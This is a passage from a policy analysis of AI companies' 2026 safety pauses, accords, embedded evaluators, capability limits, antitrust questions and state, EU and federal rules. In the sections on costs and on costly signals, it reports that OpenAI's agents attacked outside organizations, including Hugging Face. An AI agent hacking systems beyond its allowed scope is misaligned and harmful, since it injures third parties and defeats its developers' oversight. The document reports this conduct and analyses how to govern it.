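The November delay came much earlier in a model's development. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month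 to strengthen its defenses against theft, and it's unclear whether that delay was part of this one.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that Anthropic's delay applies only to pre-training. Staff can keep improving existing models, but fewer will be doing so. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

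Most of the coverage describes only Anthropic's delay to pre-training, but Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Pausing releases would be a bigger sacrifice than delaying pre-training, since a finished model could be earning money.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The wait gives staff time to find problems before the model can pass them on to later models. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days. The current 14 days include only 10 working days, half of what the European code of practice recommends for outside testing.

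OpenAI had little time to take advantage of the news before announcing news of its own. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman called for limits on superintelligence within hours.

### What it cost to slow down

OpenAI said its summer security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That equals roughly one to three and a half hours of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, when it took in about $10 billion. The new monitoring will cost more over time, though OpenAI's 20% estimate applies only to running the models it monitors in training and testing, not to its whole computing bill.

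Lost research time probably matters more than either figure, and it's much harder to price. A company that stops one training run can use the chips for something else, but its researchers still have to wait longer for their results.

After the two companies pledged to slow down, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the talk of pacing had also unsettled some of the startups that buy their models. A startup may have promised its own customers a product that only works well with the next model. It can switch suppliers, but switching won't help much if the leading suppliers all slow down.

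Any effect of the pauses on market share is hard to find. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, but insiders mostly attributed this to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, not to the pauses. The September pause could have made that model worse by interrupting work on it, although this is speculation. OpenAI's public models stayed available during both pauses, so customers had no immediate reason to leave.

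Investors treated the companies very differently, though safety doesn't seem to be the main reason. Altman said in September that safety work would delay OpenAI's share offering, and the company was still private in early December. But its flat revenue, large losses and a lawsuit from California could each also explain the delay. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei had spent the autumn calling for slower progress, which evidently didn't deter many investors.

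Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the six-week delay. Investors may have thought better security was worth the wait, or been relieved that the company wasn't doing something more drastic. Rumors that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have moved the price on their own. One morning's trading in a stock less than two weeks old can't settle how investors respond to delays, but it makes it harder for executives to say that investors will punish any delay.

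AI stocks had fallen in September after Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. This is compatible with the market's reaction to a short delay at one company, because such a delay barely affects sales of chips and computing, while an industry-wide slowdown threatens them for years.

### Whether the frontier slowed

The release dates show no obvious gap. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, had GPT-5.6 ready for outside testers by June, and released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 by the end of November. That is a new model every two or three months, both before and after its pauses. Google had returned to the front by December with Gemini 4.

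Release dates are a crude measure, however, because companies decide what to call a new model and can release a smaller improvement on time. A delay in training may also take months to affect release dates. Anthropic's decision in November can't have affected any model on sale in early December.

Some pauses may not delay a release. Suppose a model needs 10 more weeks of training and 12 weeks of security work, and a company can do both at once. If it pauses the training for two weeks, both jobs finish in week 12 and the model comes out on the original date. A third week would delay it. This is one reason that adding up the weeks of announced pauses may overstate how much progress was lost.

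The companies said that progress was speeding up. In its August post describing its pauses, OpenAI wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were "rapidly accelerating," and Amodei gave a similar reason for writing his September essay. But OpenAI also admitted there that its research had fallen behind schedule, so progress might have been even faster without the pauses.

If progress keeps speeding up, a company will give up more progress during a short pause than it used to. For example, if models improve three times as fast as before, a company that pauses for two weeks misses as much improvement as it would have missed in six weeks at the old rate. A pause of the same length can therefore put a company further behind its competitors without giving safety researchers any more time to work.

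Pauses at different times do less to slow the frontier than their total length suggests. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI and Anthropic both start at 100 on some measure of capability and improve by one point a week. OpenAI stops for two weeks, and Anthropic reaches 102. Then Anthropic stops for six weeks, during which OpenAI climbs from 100 to 106. The best model would have reached 108 by then if neither company had stopped, so their eight weeks of pauses delayed the frontier by only two weeks.

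That simplifies what happened in 2026, but the companies did stop at different times, and Anthropic's August report had found no need for a pause as long as the company followed its safeguards. The frontier probably slowed by a few weeks at most, and perhaps only by days. Eli Lifland's group also estimated the effect of a six-week delay to pre-training at only a few days.

### Which pauses were costly signals

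OpenAI's July and September pauses are weak evidence that it cared about safety, because a company that didn't care might have paused too. Its agents had attacked other organizations, and it eventually notified more than 100 of them about unauthorized activity. Almost any company in that position would stop to find out what had gone wrong, if only to avoid lawsuits and another attack. In September OpenAI went further than it had to by stopping other work as well as the affected run. That is some evidence of concern for safety, but OpenAI had just discovered that its repairs from the summer were inadequate.

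The Astra delay is better evidence. Astra hadn't attacked anyone, and OpenAI had less revenue than Anthropic and a valuable product nearly ready. It still slowed down because it couldn't rule out a danger. A company looking for an excuse to launch could have waited for firmer evidence, so OpenAI's written commitment probably affected its decision. But OpenAI also had other reasons to delay. The attack on Hugging Face had made a model's hacking abilities very hard to ignore, and California law required OpenAI to follow its own framework.

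No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, which in principle makes it the most informative of the four. But Anthropic was under outside pressure too. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition had just declared it not a safe AI lab. A company that cared only about its reputation might well have announced a six-week delay under that pressure, particularly if it could keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

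Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 people off the teams that build its models is harder to explain that way. The company loses their work on those teams while they stay in their new jobs, and they include leaders whom rivals would presumably like to hire. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those people are doing something different, or whether the company keeps to its 14-day wait. The independent evaluators could check both, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them.

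Holding back Mythos probably cost Anthropic the most in sales, since the model was finished and customers wanted it. But Anthropic was ahead in hacking ability, so it had less reason to fear losing customers. It may not have that lead in January. If OpenAI or Google has just released a much stronger model and Anthropic's security still isn't ready, Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend the delay. That decision will show more about its priorities than the first six weeks of the delay did.

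## Agreements and laws that could ease the pressure

If Anthropic's security still isn't ready in January, only Anthropic will be hurt by a longer delay, because nothing obliges OpenAI or Google to wait with it. An agreement or a law could help by penalizing companies that rush, as in the two-company game, or by giving each company better evidence that its rivals are being careful. Companies and governments have tried both, and have found it much easier to get promises than to get anyone to check or enforce them.

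### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its second pause, the leaders of six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI of every kind.) The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should have:

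1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep the models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

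These layers could make it harder for a chief executive to rush a launch, because an auditor who found a skipped test could tell the directors. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee in direct contact with the safety staff might have heard those warnings in time. But the four layers don't set a level of danger at which a company has to stop. A company could have all four in place, halve its testing time with the board's approval and still comply.

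Outsiders might never learn of a breach of the accord, since the auditor reports to the board. If they did, the company would face no legal penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, so the accord probably changed their incentives very little. Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start." The signatories did agree to meet regularly to write common standards, and the accord allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

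Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

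The alerts are the most useful part for a company worried about its rivals. OpenAI didn't fully explain its July pause until August 18, and a prompt alert could have let other companies check their own test environments sooner. Without a deadline, though, a company could delay an alert until after its next launch. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, but neither can count on Google to keep the Paris promises.

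### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies would find it easier to trust each other's promises if an independent observer could check that they were being kept. That is the main purpose of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

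Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators should be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to staff. An evaluator with this access would have a good chance of noticing if a company quietly cut a test from six weeks to three.

Anthropic has made some progress on independent evaluation. In September it chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

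Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). This is a clear improvement on the 2025 agreement that let OpenAI block some of METR's findings. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic considers some information about computing power and training commercially sensitive. OpenAI would need that kind of information to tell whether Anthropic had slowed down, so the evaluators may have to vouch for a slowdown without publishing the figures behind it.

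Another difficulty is that an evaluator has a reason to be gentle with a large client it wants to keep. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. There are also no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

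Karpf compares METR's staff with bank supervisors. The largest American banks also have outsiders working on their premises, and national banks pay for their own supervision. But their fees go to a government agency that chooses the examiners and can fine a bank or order it to change its conduct, while METR's staff can only write a report.

Even examiners with legal powers don't always use them in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator who reports a broken promise at an AI company will also need someone to act on the report, whether a board, a regulator or customers willing to leave.

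### A common limit on capability

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that competition drives progress and gives people choice, but argues that people must also choose how far AI goes. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. If every company stopped at the same limit, a careful company wouldn't fall behind a careless one by stopping.

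OpenAI wants to measure each company's progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, taken after pre-training and before post-training. Suppose a model predicts the next three fragments of a computer program and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is the average probability. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments each time. A better model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

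Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. In the example, the two models have losses of about 1.39 and 0.69. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures from tests on internal code that the company kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Because a small change in the score can accompany a large change in what a model can do, a limit would have to be very precise.

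Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity scores on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to a simple limit on computing power because much of the recent progress in AI research seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

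Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on December 4 with his own company's figures and two objections. Each company tests its models on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. Models score better on repetitive code than on unusual code, so a company could stay under a limit by testing on something harder to predict. An independent evaluator could probably fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character, since companies divide text into fragments differently.

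Kaplan's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that companies that can't improve pre-training will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The whole difference came from later training, which a limit on perplexity wouldn't restrict.

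Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how quickly models improve when their perplexity stays the same. Among reasoning models with published weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the frontier would normally gain 10 points a year on an index, a limit on perplexity would still allow about 5. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models, especially since a limit would push those companies to try harder at everything else.

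Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They said only that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki told *MIT Technology Review* in an interview published on December 7. Until the companies choose one, the proposal gives none of them a reason to change a launch date.

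### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Companies that agreed on a stopping point might be breaking American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement to fix prices or limit production without asking whether it had good effects. They judge other kinds of cooperation under the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to delay better models looks a lot like an agreement to limit production.

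Good motives may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In a 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the society was in effect arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down on safety grounds would be making a very similar argument.

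Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They say the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed his call, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The case looks weak so far because the leaders named no model or date, and OpenAI released another model two months later. A more specific agreement would do more for safety, but it would also give the plaintiffs a much stronger case.

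In his essay, Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start. AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

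Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Many would welcome government guidance instead. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the agreement. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions. Another expert suggested working through a standards organization.

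A letter of this kind would reassure companies about being sued by the government, but their customers could still sue, which is the best argument for writing an exemption into law. An exemption that covered only talks about tests, incidents and security, with a regulator present, would be much harder to abuse than one that covered release dates.

Some cooperation carries little risk even now. A company can publish a test method or warn others about an accident, and everyone remains free to launch when they like. It can also announce its own delay, as Anthropic did in November, provided it hasn't arranged for its rivals to follow. OpenAI's proposal carries high risk because the companies would be agreeing on how good their products may become.

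Antitrust law also makes a secret deal less useful to the companies. Courts don't enforce illegal contracts, so a company that broke one could keep whatever it gained. But competitors are generally free to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. OpenAI and Anthropic could jointly ask Congress to make both of them wait, although they might violate antitrust law if they simply agreed to wait.

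### What California and Europe require

A law, unlike an agreement, applies even to companies that would rather not take part. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported several laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. These include SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, so a company that tries to hide a breach risks being reported by its own staff.

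Under SB 53, a company may ignore the danger from information its model provides if similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't argue that its model's instructions for a weapon don't count because a competitor's chatbot gives them too. But the law holds each company to its own framework, including any clause about competitors. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

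Europe's AI Act is stricter. Developers must comply with it, and one way to do so is to follow the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those who sign the code agree to identify and assess severe risks, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. In most cases, they must also have outside experts test these models.

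The code allows lighter testing if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one, provided the comparable model has already passed a full assessment and the company knows enough about it. A careful rival's model could in principle serve as the standard, although companies rarely know enough about each other's models. Unlike a competitor clause, this rule doesn't let a company do less because a rival has been careless.

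The penalties differ widely. Suppose a company could earn an extra $500 million by cutting three weeks of tests. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which would hardly affect the decision. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. Even then, the company would expect to lose money by cutting the tests only if it thought the chance of having to pay the fine was above 50%. At 20%, the expected fine would be $200 million, and cutting the tests would still be profitable. Embedded evaluators could make the same fine more effective by raising the chance of getting caught.

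### Review before release in the United States

The federal government has more power over launches than its written rules suggest. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, 17 months after revoking Joe Biden's order (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it, and the order explicitly says that this is not a license.

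On June 12, within two weeks of that order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They stayed off the market until July 1. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

A company that expects the government to delay its launch has less to gain from cutting its own tests. The 19 days that Anthropic lost were probably more persuasive than a $1 million fine would have been. But companies can only prepare for a review if they know what the reviewers want, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If the decisions seem to depend on politics, a company may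 get its model approved sooner by improving relations with the White House than by improving safeguards. A rival that gets quicker approval also gains an advantage unrelated to safety.

### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei wanted Congress to regulate frontier models more like airplanes. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test them for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed. He thought stricter measures might become necessary fairly soon but said policymakers shouldn't act too early.

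By November 30 he wanted considerably more. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles he proposed for a federal law:

- **Risk assessment:** A company would assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing:** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.
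- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer would have to let them in.
- **A speed limit:** Companies might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, as Anthropic is now doing for 14 days.
- **Pacing:** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block internal use could matter most when a company is tempted to rush. Under the June plan, a company could have kept a dangerous model off the market while using it to build the next one, perhaps extending its lead. Under the November plan, evaluators could see whether a company had started using a model too early, and the government could then block that use. Amodei also wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions, which would be a change from the review Anthropic went through in June.

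Pacing is the vaguest of the five. To enforce it, a regulator would need to measure how fast each company was improving, and the argument over perplexity shows how hard it is to find a measure that companies can't get around. A waiting period is much easier to enforce because the regulator only has to compare two dates.

Amodei argues that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Congress has been slow to regulate them. Khan (2026) reports that in June a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI proposed a federal framework based on recent and pending state laws. The White House (2026) also had a legislative framework, but it was still only a proposal in July. By December federal legislation had largely stalled.

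Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told *Newsweek* that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing, because they have seen that inaction hurt them in the midterms.

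### Companies and countries outside the rules

Each of these remedies works less well if it leaves out an important competitor. Suppose every large American developer except one had to wait 60 days before using a new model for research. Over three generations of models, the exempt company would get 180 extra days of research with its best models. The others would soon have a strong reason to leave the agreement or lobby against the law.

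Models with published weights leave an even bigger gap, because a government can't recall them and people can keep improving them with further training. If the developer is in China, American regulators may not get to test the model before its release, though they could stop American cloud companies from hosting it.

To hold China back while American companies slow down, Amodei would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting data centers abroad, protect model weights from theft, and crack down on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. These measures could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for testing, but they also give China less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together. In September, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei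 welcomed. The hotline could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

In the United States, strict rules could protect the companies that are already ahead. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation averages at least $200 million a year, which is a little over one day's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Spending that much would ruin most startups. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a small company could then build a very dangerous model and still have fewer duties than a large one.

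A shared fund could pay for evaluations of small companies' models without ruining those companies. If every developer paid 0.3% of its revenue, Anthropic would contribute about $200 million a year, while a startup with revenue of $100 million would pay $300,000. Evaluators could then focus on the most dangerous models, whoever developed them, and wouldn't depend on any one company for their income.
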